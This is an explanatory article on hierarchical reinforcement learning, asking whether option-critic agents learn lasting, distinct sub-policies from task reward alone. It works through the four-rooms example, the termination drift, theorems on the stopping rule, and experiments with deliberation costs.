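# Does a learned controller over sub-policies develop hierarchical reinforcement learning on its own?

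## Controllers, sub-policies and what "unaided" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most agents choose one small action at a time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work between two levels. A controller picks a course of action, such as going to the next room, and a sub-policy carries it out over many small steps. Researchers have built such agents since the early 1990s, and in many of them the designer chose the courses of action. It is much less clear what happens when nobody chooses them, and a controller and several untrained sub-policies learn only from the reward for the task. The sub-policies might become lasting, distinct and reusable skills, or they might do so only when someone deliberately encourages it.

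In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) credit a good hierarchy with better exploration, easier tracing of results to the decisions behind them, and skills that carry over to new tasks. They also warn that finding the hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task without one. Whether a hierarchy can develop during ordinary training matters in practice because it would spare designers that extra data and computation.

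In a 2020 online discussion of learning algorithms that emerge in trained networks, one participant used hierarchical reinforcement learning as a comparison. The participant said it would have made sense in 2015 to ask how likely the models of 2020 were to consist of a policy that picks "tactics", each of them also a policy, but that by 2020 this design seemed mostly not to have helped. This was an impression rather than a survey, and it concerned whether the design helps, not whether the structure forms.

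### A robot in four rooms

A small example from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduces most of the vocabulary. A robot has to reach a goal on a grid that walls divide into four rooms, connected by one-cell doorways. The *state* is the robot's situation, here the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right. An action moves the robot in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9, but the robot stays put if it bumps into a wall. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

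A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual version of the grid has 104 free cells, so a policy for this robot is a table with 104 rows and four columns. Training adjusts the table to raise the *return*, the total reward with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a discount between 0 and 1. Sutton and colleagues set it at 0.9. A robot that collects its reward on the tenth step has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and one that needs twenty steps gets about 0.14, so discounting favors faster routes without a separate instruction to hurry.

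The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The value of a cell equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next cell. Many learning methods use this recursion to work backwards from the goal. Cells beside the goal get accurate values first, then their neighbours, and so on across the grid, which is slow when the goal is far away.

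A robot with one such table, choosing a basic action at every step, is a *flat agent*.

### Options

The most common way to add a second level is the *option*. It has three parts: a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination function β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. Sutton and colleagues wrote eight options for the four rooms, one for each of the two doorways in each room. An option for the east doorway may start anywhere in its room or in the room's other doorway. Its policy follows the shortest path to the east doorway. Its β is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere else, including the doorways.

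The robot stands in the upper-left room, and the controller picks the east-doorway option. The option's policy then controls the robot until the option stops. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the robot moves or slips, and β at the new cell determines the chance that the option stops. When it stops, the controller chooses again based on the current cell.

If β is 1 everywhere, the option lasts one step, which is how an ordinary action fits the definition of an option. If β is 0 everywhere, the option never ends, so the controller chooses only once and the agent is effectively flat. Options between these extremes have *temporal extension*, meaning they run for many steps. A constant β of 1/10 gives an option that lasts ten steps on average.

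While an option runs, the robot's next move depends on both the option and the current cell. Two robots in the same cell may walk in opposite directions because one is heading for the east doorway and the other for the south. A flat policy that takes only the current cell as input cannot do this.

The mathematics needs one change. The bare grid is a *Markov decision process*, meaning that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that such a process, together with any fixed set of options, forms a *semi-Markov decision process* for a controller that lets each option run until it stops. Decisions in it last for varying numbers of steps. Say that option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′. It collects

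R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

on the way, and the value of choosing it is

Q(s, o) = E[R + γᵏV(s′)]

where E stands for the average over chance events and V(s′) is the value of the state in which the option ends. The new element is the exponent k, which discounts the future by the time the option took. An option that walks eight unrewarded steps to a doorway worth 0.5 is itself worth 0.9⁸ × 0.5, or about 0.22. Standard learning rules carry over. In the options version of Q-learning, the agent waits until an option ends and then moves its estimate of Q(s, o) part of the way towards R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′), the reward it collected plus the discounted value of the best option available next.

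With the doorway options, planning went room by room instead of cell by cell. Sutton and colleagues put the goal in a doorway and recomputed all values in repeated sweeps. Two sweeps with the doorway options produced a complete optimal policy, while two sweeps with basic actions left most cells with a value of zero. When the goal was moved to the middle of a room, planning with the doorway options alone could not find a route to it. In a learning experiment, the robot that had only those options did worst in the long run, since it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between doorways. Adding the basic actions back solved this problem.

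These experiments measure how much a well-chosen hierarchy helps an agent that already has one. The experimenters supplied the doorways as subgoals. In a further experiment the agent learned the route for each option, but the experimenters still assigned a subgoal value of 1 for ending at the option's target doorway. Sutton and colleagues say they do not address where subgoals come from. They also observe that basic actions can eventually do as well as options, so the task does not require a hierarchy.

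In a related design, a manager sets goals and a worker learns to reach them, instead of a controller choosing among options. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton describe a version that rewards the worker for reaching the manager's goal even when that goal doesn't help with the larger task.

### Four tests for hierarchical structure

It is tempting to look at an agent with a controller and eight options, see that it outperforms an agent with one, and conclude that it has learned a hierarchy. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, show why this does not follow. They studied option-critic, a method from 2017 that learns sub-policies, termination functions and controller together from the return. Its best-known result is that the robot in the four rooms reaches the goal faster as the number of options grows. Liu and Jing repeated the comparison with every option forced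 to stop after every step, so that nothing could last. In a version of the task that charges the robot 1 per step, the expected number of steps to the goal hardly changed:

| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced stop at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The improvement is real, but it does not come from temporal extension. Liu and Jing point out that adding options also adds separately trained lower-level policies and shifts more decisions to the controller, and that a curve of scores cannot separate these effects.

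Slots for sub-policies are therefore neither evidence of hierarchy nor necessary for it. Klissarov and colleagues note that a single network may hold options implicitly in its weights, and argue that hierarchy lies in how an agent defines and learns behaviour, not in how its parts are arranged. The evidence has to come from behaviour, and four tests cover most of what people mean by "hierarchy".

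The average number of steps between the controller's choices measures how long sub-policies last. An average close to one means no temporal extension. An average close to the length of the whole task is no better, because one sub-policy is then doing everything. *Learning Reusable Options for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains options to stop as rarely as possible while still producing good behaviour with high probability.

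We can check whether two sub-policies differ by comparing their action probabilities in the same state. The 2020 method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they match. It adds up the divergence along a trajectory and averages over all pairs of options. However, a high score is easy to get. Sub-policies with random starting weights differ before any training, and two sub-policies may differ only in cells that the robot never visits. The sub-policies must differ in states the robot visits, and in ways that matter for the task.

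*They are reusable.* A route to the east doorway serves every goal beyond it, so a robot that has learned the route as a unit should benefit when the goal moves. Kamat and Precup (2020) tested this in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* by moving the goal, after 1,000 episodes, from the east doorway to a random place in the lower-right room. They compared option-critic with their variant, which rewards options for behaving differently from one another. The two had learned the original task at nearly the same speed, but the variant recovered faster after the move, by almost 70 steps. This suggests reuse, although sub-policies that merely relearn quickly would produce the same curve. A stricter test freezes the sub-policies, so that training no longer updates them, and lets only a new controller learn.

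*Changing the controller's choice changes behaviour.* One can test this by putting the robot in the same cell twice, forcing the east-doorway option the first time and the south-doorway option the second, and checking whether it ends up in different rooms. The lower level may ignore the controller's signal or use it as a code with no stable meaning. *FeUdal Networks*, a manager-and-worker system, guards against this by training the manager separately from the worker. Without that separation, according to *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the manager's goals would be "just internal latent variables of the model".

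An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, options that last one step may differ sharply, but the controller's choice then decides only the next move. Kamat and Precup list three ways learned option sets degenerate, a failure known as option collapse: options shrink to single actions, one option takes over the whole task, or several become near copies. Options that shrink to single actions fail the test of duration, while near copies fail the test of difference and also make the controller's choice irrelevant.

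### Aids and the unaided case

An *aid* is anything beyond the task reward that pushes an agent towards hierarchy. The table lists aids from mild to strong, but the order is approximate because a bonus with a large weight can push harder than a loosely specified subgoal.

| Aid | What the experimenter adds | Effect on the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Many tasks with shared parts, such as several goals beyond one doorway | Makes reuse pay |
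| Switching cost | A small penalty whenever the controller changes sub-policy | Favours lasting sub-policies |
| Diversity reward | A bonus for sub-policies that act differently in the same state | Favours difference |
| Separate stopping objective | A target other than reward for the termination function | Shapes how long options last and where they end |
| Fixed duration | A clock that allows a new choice only every so many steps | Guarantees that sub-policies last |
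| Subgoal reward | Payment to the worker for reaching the manager's goal | Gives the controller's choice a meaning |
| Prior training | Sub-policies that learned elsewhere, often frozen | Supplies skills before the controller starts |
| Hand-written structure | Subgoals, sub-policies or a whole task breakdown | Leaves the controller little to learn except when to use each part |

Some aids can be adjusted in strength. Kamat and Precup train on (1 − τ) times the task reward plus τ times the diversity bonus, so the aid disappears as τ goes to zero. Other aids act on only one component. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains the stopping rule for predictability while the options' policies still maximise the same task reward, and this was enough to keep the options from collapsing onto one policy. Two designs from the late 1990s that Klissarov and colleagues describe are among the strongest aids.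 In hierarchies of abstract machines, the designer writes a partial program, for example that a robot which has picked up an object must carry it to a door, and the agent learns only the choices left open, such as which object to pick up. In MAXQ, the designer lays out a tree of subtasks, and the agent learns how to do each one.

A study of an aided agent can still provide evidence about emergence, because an aid weakens the evidence from the test it targets but may leave the other tests informative. If a clock holds every choice in place for ten steps, sub-policies that last ten steps are not evidence of emergence. But if those sub-policies also come to differ from one another, and a new controller can use them on a new task, training has added something the clock did not supply.

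In the *unaided* case, the agent starts with an untrained controller and untrained sub-policies. It learns all of its parts together, including when each sub-policy should stop, using only the reward from a single task. Option-critic in the four-rooms environment comes close, but a person still chose the number of options, the discount factor and the amount of random exploration.

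## Theory: what maximising reward does and does not favour

An agent that learns from return alone will develop lasting sub-policies only if they raise its return or if the learning process happens to produce them. Theory gives little reason to expect that they raise return. On the learning process, it shows that a suitable hierarchy can make learning and planning much more efficient, but most of the proofs assume that someone has already supplied part of the structure.

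### Some flat policy is already optimal

In the four-rooms grid, the best return the robot can expect from a cell s satisfies

V*(s) = max over actions a of E[r + γV*(s′)]

The right-hand side depends only on the cell and the action, not on how the robot got there. A robot that takes a maximising action in every cell therefore collects the best possible return, and a table with one action per cell describes its behaviour completely. More generally, every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, as *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) states in its preliminaries.

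A controller with options can at most match that table, because the robot still takes one basic action per step whichever option is running. It can match it in many ways. Suppose moves never slip and the goal is ten steps away. One agent runs a single option the whole way. Another picks a new option at every step, and each option happens to make the right move. A third walks from doorway to doorway with options that each last several steps. All three reach the goal on the tenth step and earn the same return, so maximising reward does not favour the third.

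The argument assumes that the agent observes the full state. If the robot's sensors could detect a doorway ahead but not which one, the identity of the running option would act as a small memory, and an agent with options could do better than any flat policy that sees only the current reading. The argument also concerns the best of all possible policies. A 104-row table can hold the best policy for the four rooms, but a small neural network may be unable to represent the best flat policy for a harder task.

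### Why learned stopping drifts towards every step

A tie in return would leave the duration of options to chance. Option-critic also trains the termination function on the return, which pushes the duration in one direction.

Suppose the robot arrives in state s while option o is running. With probability β the option stops and the controller picks the best option available, and otherwise o continues. The expected return from that moment is

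U = (1 − β) Q(s, o) + β max Q(s, o′)

Raising β by a small amount changes U in proportion to max Q(s, o′) − Q(s, o). The same quantity with its sign reversed is the *option advantage*:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)

The maximum runs over all options, including o itself, so A is never positive. An update that follows the slope of U can therefore only raise β or leave it unchanged.

Suppose two options are worth 5 and 4 in some cell, and β is the probability that the running option stops there. If the robot arrives with the weaker option running, the expected value on arrival is U = 4(1 − β) + 5β = 4 + β, which is highest when β = 1 and the option always stops. If it arrives with the stronger one running, U = 5 whatever β is, so the update is zero. In the version of option-critic that Liu and Jing study, β is the sigmoid of an adjustable parameter, and the learning rate is 0.25. Starting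 from β = 0.5, one update with an advantage of −1 (4 − 5) raises the parameter by 0.0625 and β to about 0.516, and the next visit with the weaker option running raises β again.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. Suppose both options are worth 5 but their estimates fluctuate during training. Whenever an option looks worse than its rival, its β rises. When it looks better again, nothing lowers β, so the errors' effects on β accumulate instead of cancelling out.

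The stronger option gets a slight push to continue if the update compares Q(s, o) with the average value under a controller that still explores, rather than with the maximum. Suppose two options are worth 5 and 4, and the controller picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks the stronger one. The average is then 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 4 = 4.95, so the stronger option has an advantage of +0.05 and the weaker one has −0.95. The push disappears as exploration fades.

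An option can also stop without the controller switching to a different one. If the controller chooses the same option ten times in a row, an observer sees ten steps of consistent behaviour. The drift still removes commitment, because the controller can change course at each step. A penalty for switching can counteract the drift, but it changes the objective.

### Three theorems about the stopping rule

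The drift is towards continuing the running option only if that is worth strictly more than handing control back. In September 2026, Liu and Jing proved three results about agents that follow this rule or that stop the running option at every step.

In the first case, the controller and the stopping test use the same value estimates. The running option can never be worth more than the best available option, so the test ends it at every step. The agent therefore takes the same actions as one that always ends its option after one step, and the learned termination function has no effect.

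In the second result, the controller explores but the stopping test does not. Liu and Jing believe option-critic works this way, because its stopping test uses raw value estimates and it explores only when the controller chooses an option. Their example has a single state and two options with two actions each. Both actions of the good option give a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. Both actions of the bad option always give 1/2. The controller scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / N), where t is the step number and N is the number of times the agent has tried that action. It ranks options by their highest-scoring action. The bonus grows while an action goes untried, so a neglected option eventually ranks first and should be tried again.

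The agent first tries each action once, starting with the good option's actions. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option give no reward. Its estimated value is then 0, the bad option's is 1/2, and the bad option is running. The bonus eventually puts the good option first in the controller's ranking. But the stopping test compares the estimates without the bonus, 1/2 for continuing against 0 for switching, so the bad option keeps running. The agent never tries the good option again, and its estimate stays at 0.

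*Regret* is the total reward an agent loses compared with making the best choice at every step. Each step with the bad option costs 1/4 on average, so over T steps the expected regret is at least

1/16 × 1/4 × (T − 2) = (T − 2)/64

On the same problem, an agent that always stops has a regret of at most 64 ln T plus about 2. Over a million steps, the earlier bound is roughly 15,625 and this one is roughly 886. The earlier figure is an average over very unequal runs, because the unlucky sixteenth lose about 250,000 each. The two bounds cross at around 44,000 steps, so the theorem does not show any harm in shorter training.

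Starting afresh with each new episode does not remove the problem. Liu and Jing give a two-step task in which only the bad option is available at the first step, so it is always running when the agent reaches the real choice, and the agent gets stuck on it in the same way. They also show that the learned test can help. If the good option always pays 1, the bad one always pays 0 and the good one is running after the initial trials, the test keeps the agent on the good option permanently. An agent that always stops the running option occasionally retries the bad one, and has lost more reward by step 11. The learned test can therefore prevent either useful or useless exploration, depending on the problem.

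Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that, for a fixed policy with exact values, interrupting an option whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again never lowers the return and raises it in at least one state. The example above is consistent with this theorem because its values are estimates, and the stopping rule prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct them.

The third result describes an agent that always stops. Picking the option with the best available action, and then that action, amounts to picking the best option–action pair. The two-level agent is therefore equivalent to a flat agent whose actions are such pairs. With eight options and four moves it chooses among 32 pairs in every cell. Guarantees for flat learning then carry over, provided that the two levels share one consistent set of optimistic values. For the algorithm that Liu and Jing use, the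 leading term of the regret grows, apart from logarithms, as

√(HSDT)

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, D the number of pairs per state and T the number of steps. Going from four actions to 32 pairs multiplies this by √8, or about 2.8. That overstates the cost, because pairs with the same basic move have the same effect and an algorithm could pool their data.

These theorems concern the stopping rule at the end of the drift, and the second uses a simplified model that explores with confidence bonuses. Option-critic, as usually run, instead picks a random option 10% of the time, and it adjusts the termination probability β gradually. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that training the stopping rule on return helps, but they do not predict how a particular training run will go.

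### What commitment costs

In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, the same two researchers asked how much an agent loses by letting each sub-policy run to its end. Liu and Jing (2026) separate two decisions that most designs tie together. The first is whether training optimises the controller for running each sub-policy to completion or for choosing again at every step. The second is which of these the agent does after training.

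They work through a small example. A robot must go round a large obstacle, by a left or a right corridor, and pays 1 per step. The controller sets subgoals exactly five steps away, and a lower policy walks to each one by the shortest path. Two cells can carry the robot further along its corridor with probability 1/2, at no extra cost. The expected returns are:

| Controller optimised for | Every subgoal completed | New choice at every step |
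|---|---|---|
| Completed subgoals | −12 | −11 |
| A choice at every step | −14 | −8 |

The robot in the top row takes the left corridor. Without a lucky jump, it needs 12 steps whether it commits to its subgoal or chooses again. A jump carries it one cell past its current subgoal. If it is committed, it goes back to the subgoal before continuing, so it still needs 12 steps. If it chooses again, it walks on and arrives after 10 steps, so its average is 11.

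The best strategy uses the right corridor, where a successful jump covers the corridor's whole length. A robot that chooses at every step enters the jump cell and, if nothing happens, steps off and on again until the jump works. It needs one step to get there, two on average for the repeated attempts and five to finish, for an average of 8. A committed robot cannot benefit from the jump because its subgoal lies halfway along the corridor. After a successful jump it walks back to the subgoal, so it always takes 14 steps.

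Commitment at both stages thus adds four steps in this grid. Changing only how the trained agent runs removes one of them, and optimising the controller for step-by-step choice removes the other three. Liu and Jing prove that the order of the four returns, from −8 down to −14, cannot reverse in a two-level hierarchy, though some may be equal. They hold the lower-level policies fixed and assume a controller that is optimal for its own mode. With more than two levels, the result needs a further condition, because a middle level may optimise a reward that conflicts with the top level's, and choosing again more often can then lower the return.

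How much an agent loses depends on how far events can depart from its plan. The researchers also trained option-critic controllers in versions of the four rooms where a move sometimes sends the robot to a random cell. With four options, optimising the controller for step-by-step choice saved 18.6 steps when the chance of a jump was 1/6 and 48.5 when it was 1/2. When moves could only slip to a neighbouring cell, the savings showed no steady trend.

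Commitment can still be useful during training. Liu and Jing keep it for gathering data, on theoretical grounds. If the controller can interrupt at every step, a sub-policy rarely reaches the end of its own task, and much of what follows its actions is caused by other sub-policies, so it has poor data to learn from. Their preferred method gathers experience with committed sub-policies but computes the controller's values as if it could choose at every step. It drops commitment after training, and the finished agent does better without it.

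### What structure saves in learning and planning

The theoretical case for hierarchy is that it can reduce the number of mistakes an agent makes before it behaves well and the computation it needs to find a plan. The proofs differ mainly in what they assume someone has provided.

The earliest results take the options as given. According to Cipollone and colleagues, Brunskill and Li (2014) were the first to bound how much experience an agent with options needs before it is, with high probability, close to optimal. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) points out that this bound applies to semi-Markov decision processes in general and does not directly give the amount of experience needed to learn with options in an ordinary Markov decision process.

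Fruit and Lazaric fix a set of options in advance and bound the regret of a cautious learner. It keeps a range of plausible values for each option's reward, duration and destination, and plans as if the most favourable combination were true. It makes a new plan once it has doubled its data on some option. Leaving out logarithms and a term for variation in rewards and durations, the bound grows as

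D × S × √(A n)

D is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route. S is the number of states where the agent makes choices, A is the number of options, and n is the number of choices it makes. If options started and ended only at the four doorways, the robot would make choices in four cells instead of 104, and it would make fewer choices in the same time. In simple cases like this, options provably cut regret by a large factor.

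But options can also hurt, because D counts elapsed time and options that force detours increase it. The semi-Markov analysis also measures regret against the best policy that the given options allow, so low regret would not reveal the trouble that the robot with only doorway options had with a goal in the middle of a room.

*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the agent knows in advance how the states divide into regions, such as the rooms of a building, and which regions are equivalent, but not how movement and rewards work inside them. Two regions are equivalent if they match exactly in layout, movement and rewards. The analysis uses three numbers: the size of the largest region including its exits (M), the number of distinct kinds of region (K), and the total number of exit states.

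The agent learns by *posterior sampling*. Before each episode it draws one possible world from those that fit its experience so far, works out the best policy for that world and follows it. An earlier bound for this method is proportional to the number of states |S|. Wen and colleagues use the extra knowledge to replace |S| with M√K.

Suppose a building has 100 rooms, each with 25 cells and four exits, and the rooms are identical except for the one containing the goal. Then |S| = 2,500, M = 29 and K = 2, so M√K is about 41, and the bound falls by a factor of about 61. If all 100 rooms were different, M√K would be 290, and the bound would still fall by a factor of nearly 9. That remaining gain comes from knowing that a single move can lead only to another cell in the room or to one of its exits. Both factors compare upper bounds, so they do not measure how a flat agent would perform.

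A second result concerns planning once the agent knows the world. For each kind of room, the planner assigns values to the exits, for example a high value to the east door and low values to the others, and computes the best policy for those values. Each assignment yields one option. The planner then solves a smaller problem in which the only states are the exits and the starting point. In the 100-room building, with four options per room and at most 400 exit states, this takes an estimated 19 million operations, compared with 725 million for planning cell by cell, ignoring constant factors. The estimates assume, for simplicity, that the best policy never returns to a state it has left. The saving is useful only if the chosen exit values lead to good options.

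Two objections bear on what this result implies about emergence. A NeurIPS referee, in the published reviews of *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), pointed out that the agent is given the sub-problems, which is rarely possible in practice, and that the paper does not address how to discover them. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) notes that the algorithm behind the regret bound does not learn a hierarchical policy. It samples a world with repeating rooms and may solve it with an ordinary flat policy. The agent needs less experience because it knows that the rooms repeat, and it can use that knowledge without a controller or sub-policies.

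*Realizable Abstractions* goes further towards learning the lower level. The designer supplies a small high-level model, in which each state stands for a block of real states, along with estimates of how likely each move between blocks is and how much reward it brings. The agent has to learn options that make those moves happen. Cipollone and colleagues call the model realizable if, for every move, there is an option that, from every real state where the agent might enter the current block, achieves nearly the estimated reward and time-discounted chance of reaching the next block.

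Whether a model meets the requirement depends on where the blocks lie. In one example, γ is 0.95, and the exit to the next block is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. The discounted chance of reaching it is about 0.57 from the near entrance and 0.34 from the far one. A model that specifies 0.6 with a tolerance of 0.09 is acceptable for the near entrance but fails for the far one. The designer would have to draw the blocks differently or make the model less demanding.

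If the model is realizable and never underestimates what is possible, a plan made in it leads to a near-optimal policy in the real environment, and the agent can learn each option separately. The number of episodes needed grows with the number of blocks. The number of real states increases it only by making individual options harder to learn. But the guarantee on the policy's quality is loose. With γ = 0.95, a high-level discount of 0.8 and four blocks, an error of 0.001 in the model's probabilities of reaching the next block allows a loss of 8, where the highest possible value is 20.

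The paper also gives two necessary conditions for a high-level model to shorten the planning horizon. Moves between blocks must be slow compared with single steps, and rewards must be rare. If an option can leave a block in one step, or collects the maximum reward at every step inside it, the high-level model needs the same discount as the original problem and does not shorten the horizon. These conditions would rule out useful temporal extension in many tasks.

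Each option in this scheme maximises the reward collected inside the block, subject to the constraint that it leaves for the specified next block with at least the specified discounted probability. The options therefore do not come from task reward alone. In terms of the earlier list of aids, the designer has written the high-level breakdown, and the constraint acts as a subgoal reward.

Some recent work does not assume that option policies are given in advance. *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (2024) gives a regret guarantee for learning both levels together, though Liu and Jing note that it depends on structural assumptions. The 2026 paper on best policy identification gives what its authors believe is the first upper bound on how much experience is needed to learn the two levels in parallel, under stated conditions for when a hierarchy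 is efficient. So the lower level can be learned with a guarantee if the problem has a suitable structure.

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, a 2014 paper on human behaviour by Solway and colleagues, defines the best hierarchy for a set of tasks as the one that lets an agent find their solutions in the fewest attempts, measured by the geometric mean over tasks. On maps made of tightly connected clusters, the best subgoals tend to be the bottlenecks between clusters, such as doorways between rooms. The definition needs a distribution of tasks. If there is only one task and the agent has already solved it, a hierarchy cannot save any attempts. The definition also provides a way to compare hierarchies, but does not explain how an agent trained on return would arrive at the best one.

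### Which solution training reaches

Option-critic maximises a return that does not include the savings described above. Its updates favour choices that bring more reward under the agent's current behaviour, so a doorway option that would speed up later learning gets no credit for that unless it also leads to more reward now. It may do so indirectly, if the agent happens to find the goal earlier by sticking with the option and then reinforces what it did. This is plausible, but none of these theorems proves it.

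Most of the efficiency proofs concern algorithms that carefully track their uncertainty, often in tables with a row for every state, whereas agents with neural networks usually start from random weights and follow noisy gradients, with the controller, options and termination functions all changing at once. Liu and Jing say that their ordering of returns compares optimal controllers, and that they do not claim finite training will reach them.

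The termination drift comes closest to a prediction about training, because it concerns the direction of each update. The size of each update, however, is proportional to the gap in value between the running option and the best one. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 1, β moves a hundred times more slowly, and training may end while options still last for many steps. If every option has learned an optimal policy for a state, the gap is zero and β stays where it is, apart from changes caused by noise in the estimates. The options might then last a long time even though they are copies of one another.

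The sub-policies might also last and differ from each other. Liu and Jing find that in 65 of the 103 cells in the four rooms, two different moves both lie on a shortest path to the goal. Two options could take different routes through those cells without lowering the return, so maximising return neither rules out nor favours lasting, distinct sub-policies on this task. The outcome then depends on the starting weights, the learning rates and which option happens to find the goal first.

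## Experiments that learn options from task reward alone

We can watch this process in option-critic, because all its options can start out identical and learn only from the return. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents it as a way to learn options without subgoals, extra rewards, demonstrations or a set of related tasks. Apart from ordinary settings such as learning rates, the designer chooses only the number of options. Every option can start in any state, so the agent doesn't need to learn starting conditions.

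### How option-critic works

In the four rooms, the agent keeps three kinds of table. Each option has a table of preferences for each move in each cell, which determine the probabilities of the four moves, and a table of stopping probabilities β, one for each cell. The third kind holds value estimates Q(s, o, a), the return the agent expects if it makes move a in cell s while option o is running. The controller usually picks the option with the highest estimated value and occasionally picks one at random, so it needs no table of its own.

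Suppose option o is running. Its policy picks a move, and the robot lands in cell s′ and receives a reward r, which is usually 0. The agent first corrects its value estimate for that move by shifting it towards

r + γ[(1 − β) Q(s′, o) + β max Q(s′, o′)]

If γ is 0.99, β is 0.5, the running option is worth 0.6 in the new cell and the best option is worth 0.8, this target is 0.99 × 0.7, or 0.693. The agent then makes the move more likely, by an amount that depends on the move's estimated value. Some versions first subtract the option's average value in that cell, so that moves worse than average become less likely. The agent then adjusts β in the new cell using the option advantage, which tends to raise β. The option now stops with probability β, and if it does, the controller chooses again.

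All of these updates come from the task reward. Only the running option has its policy and β updated, so an option the controller doesn't select stays the same.

Bacon and colleagues set all weights to zero at the start of their four-rooms experiment. Each option therefore began as a random walk that stopped with probability 1/2 after every step. The options started out identical, so any later difference had to come from training.

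### The early results

In the test that Kamat and Precup later reused, the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, and one move in three failed and took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task about as fast as two flat agents and recovered faster after the goal moved. With four or eight options, the options were more likely to stop near the doorways, though nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful places to stop. The agent seems to have learned something like the hand-written hierarchy of 1999 by itself, although a map of where options stop more often doesn't show how long they last.

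In a second task, the agent steered a ball through a maze of obstacles. It had a near-optimal set of options after 40 episodes, and in many successful runs it used one particular option near the goal.

The most ambitious tests used four Atari games, with eight options and a neural network that learned from the screen. Option-critic beat DQN, a well-known flat agent, in three of them: Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon. The result that was easiest to interpret came from a separate agent with only two options, trained on Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. One option specialised in sequences that included the up button and the other in sequences that included the down button, and the agent ran one for a stretch and then the other.

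However, Bacon and colleagues adjusted the Atari agents' training in two ways. Options tended to get shorter during training, so they added 0.01 to the option advantage, which favours continuing whenever the running option is nearly as good as the best one. They also rewarded randomness in the option policies, which otherwise soon became deterministic. The up and down options are evidence that an agent with a mild push towards lasting options can divide a task sensibly, though the division is very simple, with each option close to a single button.

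### Two forms of collapse

Options learned from task reward alone usually end up very short. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained option-critic on four Atari games and found that the options' average stopping probability quickly rose to 100%.

Results in the four-rooms environment are similar. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) trained agents with four options for 5,000 episodes and found that the options then ran for an average of 1.46 steps. Deciding whether to stop by tossing a coin after every step would give an average of two. Episodes lasted 26.6 steps on average, during which options stopped 17.1 times but the controller switched to a different option only 7.4 times, so it chose the same option again after more than half of the stops. Counting only the switches would give stretches of about three steps.

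In the other form of collapse, one option takes over. Kamat and Precup gave option-critic two options and trained it to control simulated robots, such as a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. Over 20 runs, one option came to dominate while the other was rarely active. This happens largely because an option that is slightly better early on runs more often, so it gets more updates and improves further, while the other stays poor. When noise in the value estimates leads the controller to pick the neglected option, the robot may fall over, which lowers that option's value again.

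An agent can have both forms at once if its dominant option stops at every step and the controller keeps choosing it. Its record would contain many controller decisions, even though a single policy produced nearly all the behaviour.

### Charging the agent for stopping

The most direct remedy for short options is a switching cost. Harb and colleagues argue that following a chosen option takes little computation, whereas choosing a new one takes more. They subtract a *deliberation cost* η (eta) whenever an option stops. If V(s) is the value of letting the controller choose and A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s), the value on arriving in a state becomes

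(1 − β) Q(s, o) + β [V(s) − η] = Q(s, o) − β [A(s, o) + η]

The update now lowers β whenever A + η is positive. Suppose η is 0.02 and the best available option is worth 5. If the running option is worth 4.99, A + η is −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01, and β falls. If it is worth 4, the sum is −0.98, and β rises. The agent therefore tends to keep an option until switching would gain more than η.

Longer options also spread the cost over more steps. With γ = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs η per step, while one that continues with probability 0.9 incurs (1 − 0.99 × 0.9)η, or about 0.11η.

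The cost had a visible effect in Amidar, a maze-like Atari game in which the player has to cover as much ground as possible while avoiding enemies. Without it, options stopped at every step. With it, they ran for long stretches and stopped mainly at intersections, where the player has to choose a direction. Scores in the four games improved at moderate costs:

| Cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
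|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

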